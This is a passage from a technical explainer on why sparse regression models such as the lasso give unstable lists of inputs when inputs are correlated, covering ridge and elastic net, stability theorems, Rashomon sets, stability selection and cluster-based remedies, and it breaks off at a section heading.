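Suppose an outcome is the sum of two inputs and some noise:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$$

Each input has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.95. The signal, which is the part of the outcome that the inputs determine, has variance $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.95 = 3.9$. An analyst who can use only one input should give it a weight of 1.95, because it can stand in for most of the other one. The variance that the model misses is

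$$3.9 - 1.95^2 = 0.0975$$

or 2.5% of the signal.

The two inputs are equally good choices, so only sampling error can separate them. The analyst will keep whichever has the higher sample correlation with the outcome. If the noise has variance 1, both true correlations are 0.88. With 100 cases, the difference between the two sample correlations has a standard error of about 0.014. Either input is equally likely to have the higher one, so an analyst who repeats the study has a 50% chance of reporting the other input.

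The choice is also unreliable when one input matters more. If the true weights were 1.2 and 0.8, the analyst would still pick the weaker input about a quarter of the time with 100 cases, and would need about 700 to bring this down to 5%.

When two inputs have equal weights and a correlation of $\rho$, dropping one loses $(1-\rho)/2$ of the signal. At a correlation of 0.99, the loss is only 0.5%. But if the weights were 1.2 and 0.8 at the same correlation, the weaker input would look better in about 39% of samples of 100 cases. As two inputs overlap more, dropping one loses less of the signal, but it also becomes harder to tell which one to drop.

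### Ridge regression and the elastic net

Ridge regression and the elastic net avoid much of this problem by sharing the weight between the inputs. In made-up sample A, the covariance with the outcome is 1.97 for $x_1$ and 1.93 for $x_2$, and in made-up sample B the values are swapped. With 100 cases, a gap at least this large occurs in about a fifth of samples. The table gives the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ when penalties with $\lambda_1 = 2.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.05$ are added to the average squared error.

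| Method | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.40 and 0.60 | 0.60 and 1.40 |
| Best single input | 1.97 and 0 | 0 and 1.97 |
| Lasso | 0.72 and 0 | 0 and 0.72 |
| Ridge regression | 1.175 and 0.775 | 0.775 and 1.175 |
| Elastic net | 0.58 and 0.16 | 0.16 and 0.58 |

The data contain a lot of information about the sum of the two weights, because the inputs usually rise and fall together. They contain little about the gap between the weights, which affects predictions only when the inputs differ. In sample A, the ridge weights satisfy

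$$\text{sum} = \frac{3.90}{1.95 + \lambda_2}, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{0.04}{0.05 + \lambda_2}$$

so a penalty of 0.05 cuts the sum by only 2.5%, from 2 to 1.95, but halves the gap from 0.8 to 0.4. Ridge regression therefore shrinks mainly the part of the answer that the data cannot settle.

The lasso reduces the sum of the two weights but leaves the gap between them at 0.8 until the smaller weight reaches zero. The penalty in the table is strong enough to bring it to zero, but a weaker one would have kept both inputs. The elastic net has the same lasso penalty but keeps both inputs because its ridge penalty narrows the gap.

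Zou and Hastie call this the grouping effect and proved a limit on how far apart the weights can be. If inputs $i$ and $j$ have correlation $\rho$ and weights of the same sign, then in the basic form of the elastic net

$$\frac{|\beta_i - \beta_j|}{\sum_t |y_t|} \le \frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}$$

where each input is scaled so that its squared values sum to 1, and the outcome is measured from its mean. The numerator on the right is 0.32 when the correlation is 0.95, 0.045 when it is 0.999, and zero when the inputs are identical. The limit is weak when $\lambda_2$ is small. Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, showed that it also holds for weights of opposite sign and tightened it for models that fit the data well.

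The lasso has no such limit. Zou and Hastie observed that it tends to pick one input arbitrarily from a highly correlated group. They saw this as a serious flaw for genetic research, where scientists want to find the whole group of genes that work together.

### A proof that sparseness and stability conflict

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, proved that a large class of sparse methods, including the lasso, lacks a property called uniform stability. Suppose an analyst fits a model to a set $S$ of $n$ cases, removes case $i$ and fits the model again. Let $\ell(S, z)$ be the error on a case $z$ of the model fitted to $S$. A method has uniform stability $\beta_n$ if

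$$|\ell(S, z) - \ell(S \setminus i, z)| \le \beta_n$$

for every possible dataset of $n$ cases, every case the analyst might remove and every case the model might have to predict.

Researchers care about $\beta_n$ because it limits overfitting. If no error can exceed $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on fitted cases} + 2\beta_n + (4n\beta_n + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

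The extra terms vanish as the data grow if $\beta_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but if $\beta_n$ stays constant, the last term grows without limit and the guarantee is useless.

Ridge regression passes this test. Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that gives the proof in full, quotes a known result for squared error. If outcomes lie between 0 and $B$, the squared length of each case's list of inputs is at most $\kappa^2$, and the penalty is $\lambda$ per case, then

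$$\beta_n \le \frac{2\kappa^2B^2}{\lambda n}$$

With $B = \kappa = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, removing one of 1,000 cases can change the squared error of a prediction by at most 0.02.

Under the theorem's definition, a method is sparse if, whenever two inputs are identical in the data, at least one of the method's best solutions gives zero weight to one of them. Xu describes this as quite a weak requirement. The lasso meets it, as do methods that penalise the number of inputs directly.

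The theorem also assumes that the method ranks possible solutions sensibly. The ranking must not depend on the order of the inputs or on the values of inputs that the solutions ignore. Adding an input that is always zero must not change it, and adding a case that a solution predicts perfectly must not lower that solution's rank.

The proof uses a dataset in which a single case determines which of two otherwise identical inputs is selected. For example, suppose temperature sensors A and B gave identical readings of around 10 on 1,000 days, and the outcome on each of those days was twice the reading. On one further day, A read 0, B read 10 and the outcome was 0.

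With the odd day in the data, a lasso model that uses only sensor A fits every day almost perfectly. Without that day, the two sensors are interchangeable, and the lasso may just as well use only B. The table shows what each method predicts for the odd day, with a ridge penalty of 1 per case.

| Method | Fitted with the odd day | Fitted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0 | About 20, if it keeps B |
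| Ridge regression | 9.5 | 10.0 |

More data would not help the lasso, because even with a million days of identical readings, it could still select either sensor. For ridge regression, by contrast, 100 times as many days would reduce the change from about 0.5 to about 0.005. A fixed rule for breaking ties would not help the lasso much either. If the rule were to always select A, an unusual day with the readings swapped would cause the same failure. If the rule were to always split the weight evenly, the lasso's prediction would still jump from 0 to about 10.

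Xu and colleagues apply the same construction to the dataset and new case, with a true outcome of zero, on which the method makes its largest error. They duplicate every input and add a case in which the first copies are all zero and the second copies have the new case's values. Removing the added case from the data can change the method's error on it from zero to that largest error. So $\beta_n$ is at least the largest error the method could make with half as many inputs, and it does not shrink as the data grow.

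The ridge prediction for the odd day is stable but wrong by almost 10. Stability is only useful alongside accuracy, because a model that ignores the data and predicts the same number every time would be perfectly stable.

### What the theorem does not cover

Xu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "a sparse algorithm cannot be stable", but this depends on their definition of sparse. The elastic net is sparse in the ordinary sense, but it gives identical inputs identical weights, so their theorem does not apply to it. In *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009) proved that methods are uniformly stable if their penalties are strongly convex, which roughly means that the penalties curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The basic elastic net's penalty is strongly convex because it includes the squared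 weights. So a method can drop useless inputs and still be uniformly stable, as long as it does not choose between duplicates.

The theorem also shows only that some dataset makes the lasso's result change abruptly, not that ordinary data do. A method without uniform stability can still predict new cases well. *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (2020) gives a guarantee for methods that search for the best set of $k$ inputs. The proof considers one fixed set at a time, for which the model can be stable because no inputs have to be chosen. It then accounts for the search by requiring the guarantee to hold for all possible sets at once.

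There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten inputs from 1,000, but this weakens guarantees of this kind less than it might seem to, because they depend on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 54. In *Stability and Risk Bounds of Iterative Hard Thresholding*, Yuan and Li used stability to obtain similar guarantees for a method that repeatedly improves the fit and then sets all but the $k$ largest weights to zero. Ignoring logarithms of the number of cases $n$, the method's excess error falls at least as fast as $\sqrt{k\log(p)/n}$, where $p$ is the number of possible inputs, and faster when the signal is strong.

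Uniform stability measures changes in error rather than changes in the list of inputs, which matters most to anyone who wants a reliable explanation. If sensors A and B always agreed, a model could switch between them at every refit without changing its predictions, as with salary and income. The proof therefore requires at least one day on which the sensors disagree.

The theorem concerns inputs that exist before the analyst fits the model. Features learned from a neural network can behave differently, and may even become more stable as they become sparser.

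### Accurate predictions from an unstable list

Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, examined why the lasso often predicts well from genetic data even though few causes seem unlikely. In their model, a few hidden factors, such as biological processes that involve many genes, drive both the outcome and the inputs:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{m} b_k f_k + \text{noise}, \qquad x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_{kj} f_k + \text{noise}_j$$

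There are $m$ factors and $p$ inputs, with $p$ much larger than $m$. The researcher sees the inputs but not the factors.

In the simplest case, the outcome is a single factor plus noise, and each input is the same factor plus its own independent noise. The factor and each input's noise have variance 1. Every input contains some information about the factor that the others lack, so the best model uses them all. The table shows the best weights for different numbers of inputs.

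| Inputs used | Weight on each | Total weight | Share of the signal captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.95 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 99.9% |

If the true model uses all 1,000 inputs but any 20 of them capture 95% of the signal, there are more than $10^{41}$ equally good ways to choose 20 inputs. Two models with no inputs in common would have a Jaccard index of zero, but their predictions would have a correlation of 0.95.

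The total weight in the table never exceeds 1, however many inputs there are. Bratsberg and colleagues proved that the total weight also stays below a fixed limit in the general model if each factor still affects a reasonable share of the inputs as $p$ grows and the noise variances stay within fixed limits.

A limit on the total weight is enough for the lasso to predict well. The true weights $\gamma$ are one of the solutions it could choose, so it will choose different weights $\hat\gamma$ only if their average squared error plus $\lambda$ times their total weight is at least as low. It follows that

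$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i^*)^2 \le 2\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\gamma_j|$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the lasso's prediction and $y_i^*$ is the prediction from the true weights. The penalty must be large enough to outweigh chance correlations between the inputs and the noise. The number of non-zero weights does not appear in the formula. The number of possible inputs has only a small effect, through the size of penalty that is needed. A standard choice of $\lambda$ grows with $\sqrt{\log p}$, so going from 1,000 inputs to 10,000 raises it by about 15%.

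This also explains why the lasso did badly in the earlier example of a dense truth, with 100 uncorrelated inputs each weighted 0.1. The total weight there was 10, compared with 2 in the sparse version that could predict equally well. Spreading the same signal over more inputs raises the total weight when the inputs are uncorrelated, but not necessarily when they share a few hidden factors.

Bratsberg and colleagues also proved a tighter limit on the error, and this limit falls as the number of inputs grows. With three hidden factors and the same total weight, however, it can fall by at most about 17%. The proof is therefore stronger evidence that extra inputs do little harm than that they help much.

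In their simulations, the lasso's predictions became more accurate as the number of inputs rose, but its weights moved further from the true ones. The simulations used three hidden factors, 100 cases and between five and 10,000 inputs, with each factor affecting a fifth of the inputs. The lasso can't keep more inputs than there are cases, so with 10,000 inputs it used at most 1% of them. The researchers left out the results for exactly 100 inputs, where double descent often made the predictions much worse.

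In a smaller test, they reran an example from Zou and Hastie with six inputs. Three were noisy copies of one hidden factor and three of another, with one copy in each group reversed in sign. The elastic net's weights were much closer to the true ones, but the lasso predicted new cases better. They compared the methods with total weights set to the same fraction of the least-squares total, such as 75%. An analyst would tune each method separately, which might narrow the difference. The main simulations did not include ridge regression, so they show that the lasso can predict well from dense data but not that it is the best choice.

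Bratsberg and colleagues describe the lasso's selections as "unstable as a prediction rule, but stable as a prediction". They call the prediction stable because its accuracy was similar for fitted and new cases, but they did not compare the predictions of refitted models. Two models that both predict almost as well as the best one must make fairly similar predictions, but these can differ by more than the models' accuracy suggests. If each model misses 2.5% of the signal's variance, their predictions can differ by up to 10% of that variance. In the example with two overlapping inputs, the two single-input models differ by 9.75%, because they tend to be wrong in opposite directions. Their average accuracy is the same, but a person with a high value of $x_1$ and a low value of $x_2$ could get quite different predictions from them.

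The predictions also remain accurate only while the inputs stay strongly correlated. If the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ fell from 0.95 to 0.5, the old single-input model would miss 32% of the signal instead of 2.5%, while a model with a weight of 1 on both inputs would miss nothing. A hospital that relies on a short list of genes faces the same risk if it starts treating a different population or changes its laboratory equipment.

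Scientists often report the genes in a sparse model as important and treat them as possible drug targets. The researchers mainly warn against this interpretation, because in a model with hidden factors, a selected gene may be no more important than thousands that the lasso left out. Studies of breast cancer have produced very different gene lists that predict about equally well. Even if only one gene in a group affects a disease directly, the best predictive model may be dense, because measurements of that gene's activity contain errors that related genes help to correct.

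The argument depends on there being few hidden factors. Bratsberg and colleagues accept that the lasso is unlikely to work well when there are many such factors. They note that single-letter differences in DNA may fit the assumption of sparseness better than gene activity does.

### Why the lasso can score as more stable than ridge regression

Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, found that the lasso was generally more stable than ridge regression, which seems to contradict the theorem. They fitted several kinds of model to ten public datasets with between 208 and 581,012 cases. For each method and dataset, they divided the cases into ten groups and fitted a model to every set of nine groups. They did this five times, with new groups each time, and compared all pairs of the resulting 50 models.

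Guidotti and Ruggieri made this comparison with Kendall's τ, the correlation that Fürnkranz and colleagues used for preferences between rules. Here it compares two rankings of the inputs by the size of their weights, and it is higher when more pairs of inputs are in the same order in both. Guidotti and Ruggieri attribute the lasso's higher score to its use of fewer inputs.

An example with ten inputs shows why this matters. Suppose two refits of a ridge model agree on which two inputs have the largest weights but put them in opposite orders. The other eight weights are tiny and come in a random order each time. Of the 45 pairs of inputs, about 15 change order (the top two and half of the 28 pairs among the rest), so τ is

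$$\frac{30 - 15}{45} = 0.33$$

Two lasso models again rank the same top two inputs in opposite orders and set the other eight weights to zero. If the software lists tied inputs in a fixed order, such as alphabetically, only one pair changes and τ is $(44-1)/45 = 0.96$. The ridge models disagree about the important inputs to exactly the same extent, but their τ is lower because they also rank eight inputs that hardly matter.

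The measure can be high even when the inputs change completely. If one lasso model keeps only A and B, the next keeps only C and D, and ties follow a fixed order, then only four of the 45 pairs change order. This makes τ 0.82, although the Jaccard index is zero. A version of τ that corrects for ties would be −0.24. Guidotti and Ruggieri do not specify how they treated ties, so it is hard to know how much of the lasso's advantage reflects real agreement.

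They also compared which inputs the models used, regardless of weight. On a large census dataset, both the lasso and ridge regression scored close to 1, though ridge regression would score high anyway because it keeps every input. Across the linear models, those that used a larger share of the inputs tended to have more similar sets of inputs, which is the opposite of the result for τ.

The penalties made the comparison more uneven. Guidotti and Ruggieri left both at the software's default setting of 1, but the software applies the ridge penalty to the total squared error and the lasso penalty to half the average. With thousands of cases, the ridge penalty is negligible, and they note that least squares with no penalty behaved the same way. The lasso penalty is so severe that, for a yes-or-no outcome, it would remove every input that had been put on a common scale. Any inputs it kept were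 therefore probably those measured on large numerical scales. Their scale, rather than their importance, would then make the selection very stable.

The refits also changed the data only slightly. Two models from the same round of ten shared eight-ninths of their cases, whereas a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original cases on average. A lasso selection that stays the same across such similar samples may still change in a new study.

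## Equally accurate models that give different explanations

When two inputs carry much of the same information, a model can drop either of them and lose very little accuracy, so quite different models can be almost as accurate as the best one. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing.

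### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, give the definition as

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the kind of model (all linear models with at most five inputs, for example), $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the data, $L^*$ is the lowest error of any model in $\mathcal{F}$, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Other researchers set the limit at $(1+\epsilon)L^*$, so that a tolerance of 0.05 admits models with up to 5% more error than the best.

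The models in the table predict the earlier outcome $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$, where the inputs have a correlation of 0.95 and the noise has variance 1. The last column gives the rise in squared error from shuffling the values of $x_1$ across cases, a common measure of how much a model relies on an input.

| Model | Mean squared error | Rise in error when $x_1$ is scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1.00 | 2.0 |
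| $1.95x_1$ | 1.10 | 7.6 |
| $1.95x_2$ | 1.10 | 0 |

All three models are within 10% of the lowest error. An analyst who wants a model with a single input will report the second or the third, and readers may conclude either that only $x_1$ matters or that it does not matter at all. Each report describes its own model accurately but is misleading about the outcome. As Edelhertz and colleagues point out, anyone who accepts the best model as the truth is assuming that a negligible difference in error is meaningful.

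There is no agreed value for the tolerance, and a small dataset makes the choice harder, because the models that do well on one sample are not exactly those that would do well on the whole population. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, calculate how much an analyst must widen the tolerance to be confident of including every model that belongs in the population's Rashomon set. If the errors lie between 0 and 1 and the models carry no penalty, the extra tolerance is

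$$\epsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $C$ is at least the number of models in the population's set and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing one. With 1,000 cases, a million models and a 5% chance of a miss, this comes to 0.09, or nine percentage points of accuracy. With 100,000 cases it is just under one point. The formula is cautious, but it suggests that a tight tolerance on a small dataset can exclude models that are as good as the ones it keeps.

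### Ten thousand models of the same tumours

Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, examined how much the choice of model affects a published list of genes. The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour samples that also includes some normal tissue. Bensmail kept the 1,000 genes whose activity varied most and told tumours from normal tissue with logistic regression, which turns a linear model's weighted sum into a probability. Bensmail fitted models with 100 different strengths of ridge penalty on each of 100 random divisions of the patients, for a total of 10,000 models. Within each division, every model learned from the same patients, so only the penalty could make the models differ.

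These models are dense, and only the report is sparse, because it ranks the genes by their contribution to the predictions and lists just the top 50. Bensmail did not test the lasso.

The average accuracy on held-out patients was 98.4%. Models with a strong penalty were 0.21 percentage points more accurate than models with a weak one, but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions with a strong penalty and in none with a weak one, while CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions with a strong penalty and 87 with a weak one. The ranking changed gradually with the penalty, and the average top-50 lists from the two ends of the penalty range still shared about 34 genes (a Jaccard index of about 0.5).

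Whether the models count as equally accurate depends on the tolerance. Bensmail allowed a difference of one percentage point, as earlier researchers had. The weakly penalised models were only 0.21 points less accurate, but this raised the error rate from roughly 1.5% to 1.7%, or about 14% more errors. They were also less accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions. With a relative tolerance of 10%, a typical weakly penalised model would fall outside the Rashomon set. Models just on either side of the middle of the change differed in accuracy by only about 0.06 points.

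Researchers who study genes often fit models at a range of penalty strengths and average the explanations. Bensmail simulated 50 analysts who each did this with ten penalty strengths on ten divisions of the patients, then reported the 50 genes that ranked highest in the average. The software describes the penalty by its inverse, $C$, so a low $C$ means a strong penalty. The table shows how moving the centre of the analysts' range affected 11 genes that were reliably in the top 50 only at the strong end and four that were reliably there only at the weak end.

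| Centre of the range of $C$ | $C$ of the fitted model closest to the list | Share of the 11 strong-penalty genes listed | Share of the 4 weak-penalty genes listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.0327 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 16% | 100% |

With a conventional range, centred on 0.316, the reported list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest fitted model. Across 350 simulated analysts, the centre of the range had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the $C$ of that closest model. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the closest model has to come from the range the analyst searched. Picking a model at random from each range would still give a correlation of about 0.7. The changes in the genes are better evidence. When the centre moved from 0.01 to 10, twelve genes typical of weakly penalised models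 went from appearing on none of the lists to appearing on 40% to 100% of them.

The choice could also affect which genes a laboratory studies next. Bensmail had each simulated analyst pick the ten most promising genes, once with the range centred on 0.01 and once with it centred on 10. The two shortlists shared 6.8 genes on average, or 2.4 if the analysts first set aside 25 genes that models at every penalty strength ranked highly. But these centres differ by a factor of 1,000. When Bensmail compared the conventional range with the default range in a popular software package, the shortlists shared 9.1 genes on average, or 7.9 with the 25 genes set aside, so analysts who follow common practice would mostly agree.

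Common practice can still miss a useful gene. HMGCS2 appeared on none of the 50 lists from the conventional range. Yet it was less active in tumours than in normal tissue in 24 of the 30 groups of samples that Bensmail checked, and more active in only two. Other laboratories have also found less of its protein in bowel tumours. Only one of the conventional range's ten settings was at the strong end, so the other nine outweighed it.

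Correlation between genes is a likely cause of the changes in the rankings, although Bensmail, who has filed patent applications for the auditing method, does not claim to know why they change. The differences disappeared when Bensmail replaced the genes with uncorrelated combinations of them, but this also discarded much of the data and changed what the explanations referred to.

### A list that matches no refit

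In a second test, Bensmail reconstructed a published study that used gene activity to predict which tumours resist radiation. The reconstruction covered 915 tumour samples and 22,835 genes. Bensmail refitted the model 20 times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the samples for testing, so any two refits shared about 80% of their fitting data. Given one resistant and one sensitive tumour, the refits ranked them correctly 81% of the time on average (range 75% to 88%).

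Any two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. That is far more than the 0.1 expected by chance, but few biologists would regard the two lists as the same finding. Bensmail then averaged the explanations and took the top 50 genes, as the original researchers would have done. The closest refit shared 23 of its top 50 genes with this averaged list. On average, a gene on the list was in the top 50 of 7.4 of the 20 refits, and no gene was in the top 50 of all 20.

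Each refit's explanations came from its own test patients, so the lists might have differed because the patients did. To check, Bensmail compared explanations on groups of 40 patients. The top-50 lists from one refit were nearly the same for two different groups, with a Jaccard index of 0.89. The index was only 0.11 when two refits were compared on the same group, so the disagreement came from the models. A separately processed version of the data gave similar results.

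This is stronger evidence against the averaged list than the first test gave, but weaker evidence about equally accurate models, because the refits varied in measured accuracy and were fitted to different samples. It also comes from a reconstruction that is slightly less accurate than the original, and the averaged list is not the one the original researchers published.

### Listing every near-optimal sparse model

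Neither test included a search for all the good models. For some kinds of sparse model, researchers can now find them all, or at least list the best ones in order.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) does this for decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's score is the share of cases it gets wrong plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf, or end point. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it raises accuracy by more than one percentage point. Even with ten inputs and at most four questions in a row, more than $10^{12}$ trees may fall within the tolerance.

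Their method, SORTD, avoids building them all by assembling each tree from a left and a right part. Suppose the best left parts score 0.10 and 0.40, and the best right parts score 0.10 and 0.32. The best tree scores $0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20$. The next-best tree must replace one part with its second-best option, which gives 0.42 or 0.50. The method returns the tree that scores 0.42 and keeps the other for later. It computes further parts only when needed, and an analyst can stop at any point with the best trees found so far. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than the previous method, but it accepts only yes-or-no inputs and becomes impractical for deep trees.

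Arslan and colleagues then asked how many trees an analyst needs. They measured an input's importance by removing it, searching for the best trees again and recording how much worse the new trees were. They treated the results from the best 10,000 trees as the reference and repeated the comparison on 20 bootstrap samples of each of 29 datasets.

| Agreement with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
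|---|---|---|
| Five most important inputs (Jaccard index of at least 0.8) | 19 datasets | 26 datasets |
| Ranking of all inputs (Kendall's τ of at least 0.7) | 5 datasets | 17 datasets |

Two lists of five that differ in one input score 0.67, so 0.8 is a strict threshold. On about two-thirds of the datasets, the best tree was therefore a good guide to the most important inputs, though rarely to the order of the rest. However, if two inputs are duplicates, removing either one does not reduce accuracy, so both look unimportant by this measure even if the outcome depends on the information they share.

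For regression, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) lists the sets of at most $k$ inputs whose best-fitting model is within the tolerance. The method repeatedly splits the possible models into those that include a given input and those that do not. For each branch, it calculates a lower bound on the error of any model in the branch. If that bound is above $(1+\epsilon)$ times the lowest error found so far, it discards the branch. Graphics processors handle thousands of branches at once. On one simulated problem with 1,000 inputs, the method took about eight minutes to find the best ten-input model and prove it optimal. An earlier method that handled one branch at a time had not finished after three hours.

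Liu and Lodi studied a problem in which every hundredth input truly affected the outcome and neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.9. They kept the 1,000 best models and counted how often each input appeared. The true inputs were mostly the ones that appeared most often. The best model contained input 599 instead of the true input 600, but the two had similar importance across the 1,000 models. Someone who saw only the best model would have reported the wrong input and had no reason to doubt it.

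Counting how many models use each input can also mislead. If one of the ten inputs had nine near-copies, each of the ten versions might appear in only a tenth of the models, and a reader could dismiss them all. The list of models is also complete only for the data at hand. A new sample would produce a different list, which is why Arslan and colleagues repeated their analysis on bootstrap samples. Analysts also need a way to condense the list, because a thousand models make a long explanation even if each uses only ten inputs.

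### Stability selection

The best-known remedy for unstable lists is stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2010. The analyst runs the lasso on perhaps 100 random halves of the cases and reports the inputs that it keeps in more than a chosen share of the runs, such as 70%. The method limits the number of false discoveries under mild assumptions.

Its weakness is that overlapping inputs divide the selections among themselves. If ten inputs are equally good stand-ins for a hidden cause and the lasso keeps one of them at random each time, each is selected in about 10% of runs, and a much weaker input that overlaps with no others can easily be selected more often than any of them.

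Faletto and Bien (2022) proved in *Cluster Stability Selection* that this can happen and demonstrated it in a simulation with 200 cases and 100 inputs. Ten inputs were stand-ins for a hidden variable with a large effect, ten had smaller effects of their own and 80 had none. Any one of the stand-ins would have improved predictions more than any other input, but stability selection tended to leave them all out. At most model sizes, it predicted worse than the lasso alone. It also had the most stable selections at most sizes, because it ignored the stand-ins and chose the weaker inputs in the same order each time. A method can therefore get a high stability score because it has missed the main cause.

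Bensmail tested a similar rule on the tumour models, keeping each gene that ranked in the top 50 in at least a set share of an analyst's models. At a 30% threshold, the list had 56 genes and included 46% of the strong-penalty genes, compared with 36% for an averaged list of the same length. At 70%, it had 24 genes and included none of the strong-penalty genes. In the radiation data, a 70% threshold left four genes, and a 90% threshold usually left none. Raising the threshold makes the report sparser, but an analyst who gets an empty list cannot tell whether the data contain no reliable genes or the threshold was too strict.

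### Selecting clusters of correlated inputs

Faletto and Bien prevent vote-splitting by counting votes for clusters. The analyst first groups highly correlated inputs into clusters, then counts the share of draws in which the lasso keeps at least one member of each cluster. The cluster of ten stand-ins then gets nearly 100% of the votes. The analyst keeps the clusters with the most votes but still has to decide how to represent each one in the model.

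One option is to use only the member that the lasso kept most often. This gives the shortest model, and in the simulation it predicted better than ordinary stability selection. But its selections were less stable at most model sizes, because the choice among the ten stand-ins was still close to random. The other two options average all the members, either equally or weighted by how often the lasso kept each one. Both averages were more accurate and more stable than a single member.

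In the simulation, each stand-in had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable and with every other stand-in. A single stand-in therefore captures $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the hidden variable's variance. The average of all ten has variance $0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91$, so it captures $0.9^2/0.91 = 89\%$, which is 8 percentage points more.

The averages look sparse only because Faletto and Bien counted each one as a single term, which they acknowledge gives averaging an advantage. A hospital would have to measure ten inputs instead of one. Averages may also be harder to follow, because "the average of cluster 12" is a newly defined concept, and such concepts slowed people down in the alien experiments.

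The results were similar on real data, where the task was to predict the flowering times of 1,058 plants from 1,000 positions in their DNA. Weighted averages of clusters predicted best. At the model sizes that gave the best predictions, around 20 to 35 terms, the averaging methods were also the most stable. However, the method needs sensible clusters, and real inputs may overlap too much to divide neatly into groups.

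### Listing inputs as substitutes

*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) keeps the original inputs but tells the reader which ones are interchangeable. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ affect an outcome, and $x_2$ is a near-copy of $x_1$ and $x_4$ of $x_3$, there are four good models with two inputs each. The paper would report all four, and add that $x_2$ can replace $x_1$ and $x_4$ can replace $x_3$.

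To do this, they compare the predictions that two sets of inputs make possible. Let $P_S$ be the matrix that turns any outcome into its best prediction from the inputs in set $S$. The overlap between sets $S$ and $T$ is

$$\operatorname{trace}(P_S P_T)$$

For two single inputs, the overlap equals their squared correlation. If the true input is $x_1$, a method selects $x_2$, and their correlation is 0.95, then the overlap is 0.90 and the false positive error is 0.10. Ordinary counting would give one full false positive and one full false negative.

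Like stability selection, the procedure starts by selecting inputs on many subsamples of the data. It then builds sets of inputs whose possible predictions stay close to those of most of the selections, and searches the resulting models for inputs that can be swapped. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that it had the lowest prediction error and the most consistent results of the stability methods they compared. On real gene data it predicted about as well as the others or better, but it selected more genes, which made its models less sparse.

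An analyst can keep the report legible by listing the substitutes for each input instead of every version of the model. A model with ten inputs, each with two substitutes, has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ versions, too many for anyone to read. A table with ten rows and three inputs in each conveys the same information. It is three times as long as a single sparse model, but it shows the reader that the choice within each row was close to arbitrary.

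Inputs in the same row can replace each other only for prediction. A hospital could reasonably choose the cheapest test in each row, but the genes in a row may not be equally good drug targets.

### Reporting a range of importance

Another remedy is to report the range of each input's importance across the whole Rashomon set, instead of a list of inputs. In the two-input example, the importance of $x_1$ ranges from 0 to at least 7.6, so at least one good model works without it. An input whose whole range is well above zero matters in every good model.

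Donnelly and colleagues apply this to credit data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The percentage of a person's credit accounts with an unpaid balance seemed clearly important for predicting default when it was the only input. As they added more inputs, the range of its importance widened to include zero. An external estimate of the person's risk stayed important throughout. The first result was correct for the models available at the time, but it depended on which inputs the data included.

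The UNIVERSE method therefore also accounts for inputs that nobody recorded. Suppose the best way to predict default differs between people with secure and insecure jobs, and the data do not include job security. The analyst assumes a limit on how much error the best model for either group could have when applied to everyone. The method considers every model within that limit, plus a margin for sampling error, and reports the lowest and highest importance an input has among them. This range is reliable only if the assumed limit holds, which the recorded data cannot confirm.

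A related method from 2023, the Rashomon importance distribution, reports how importance is distributed across the good models and across resampled data, rather than just the two ends of the range. Neither method requires the analyst to pick a less accurate model. The main loss is in legibility. A table of ranges for 1,000 genes is dense, many of the ranges may include zero, and a person cannot use it to work out what a particular model will predict. Such a table suits a scientist deciding what to measure next better than a customer who wants to know why a bank refused a loan.

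### Whether an average explains any model

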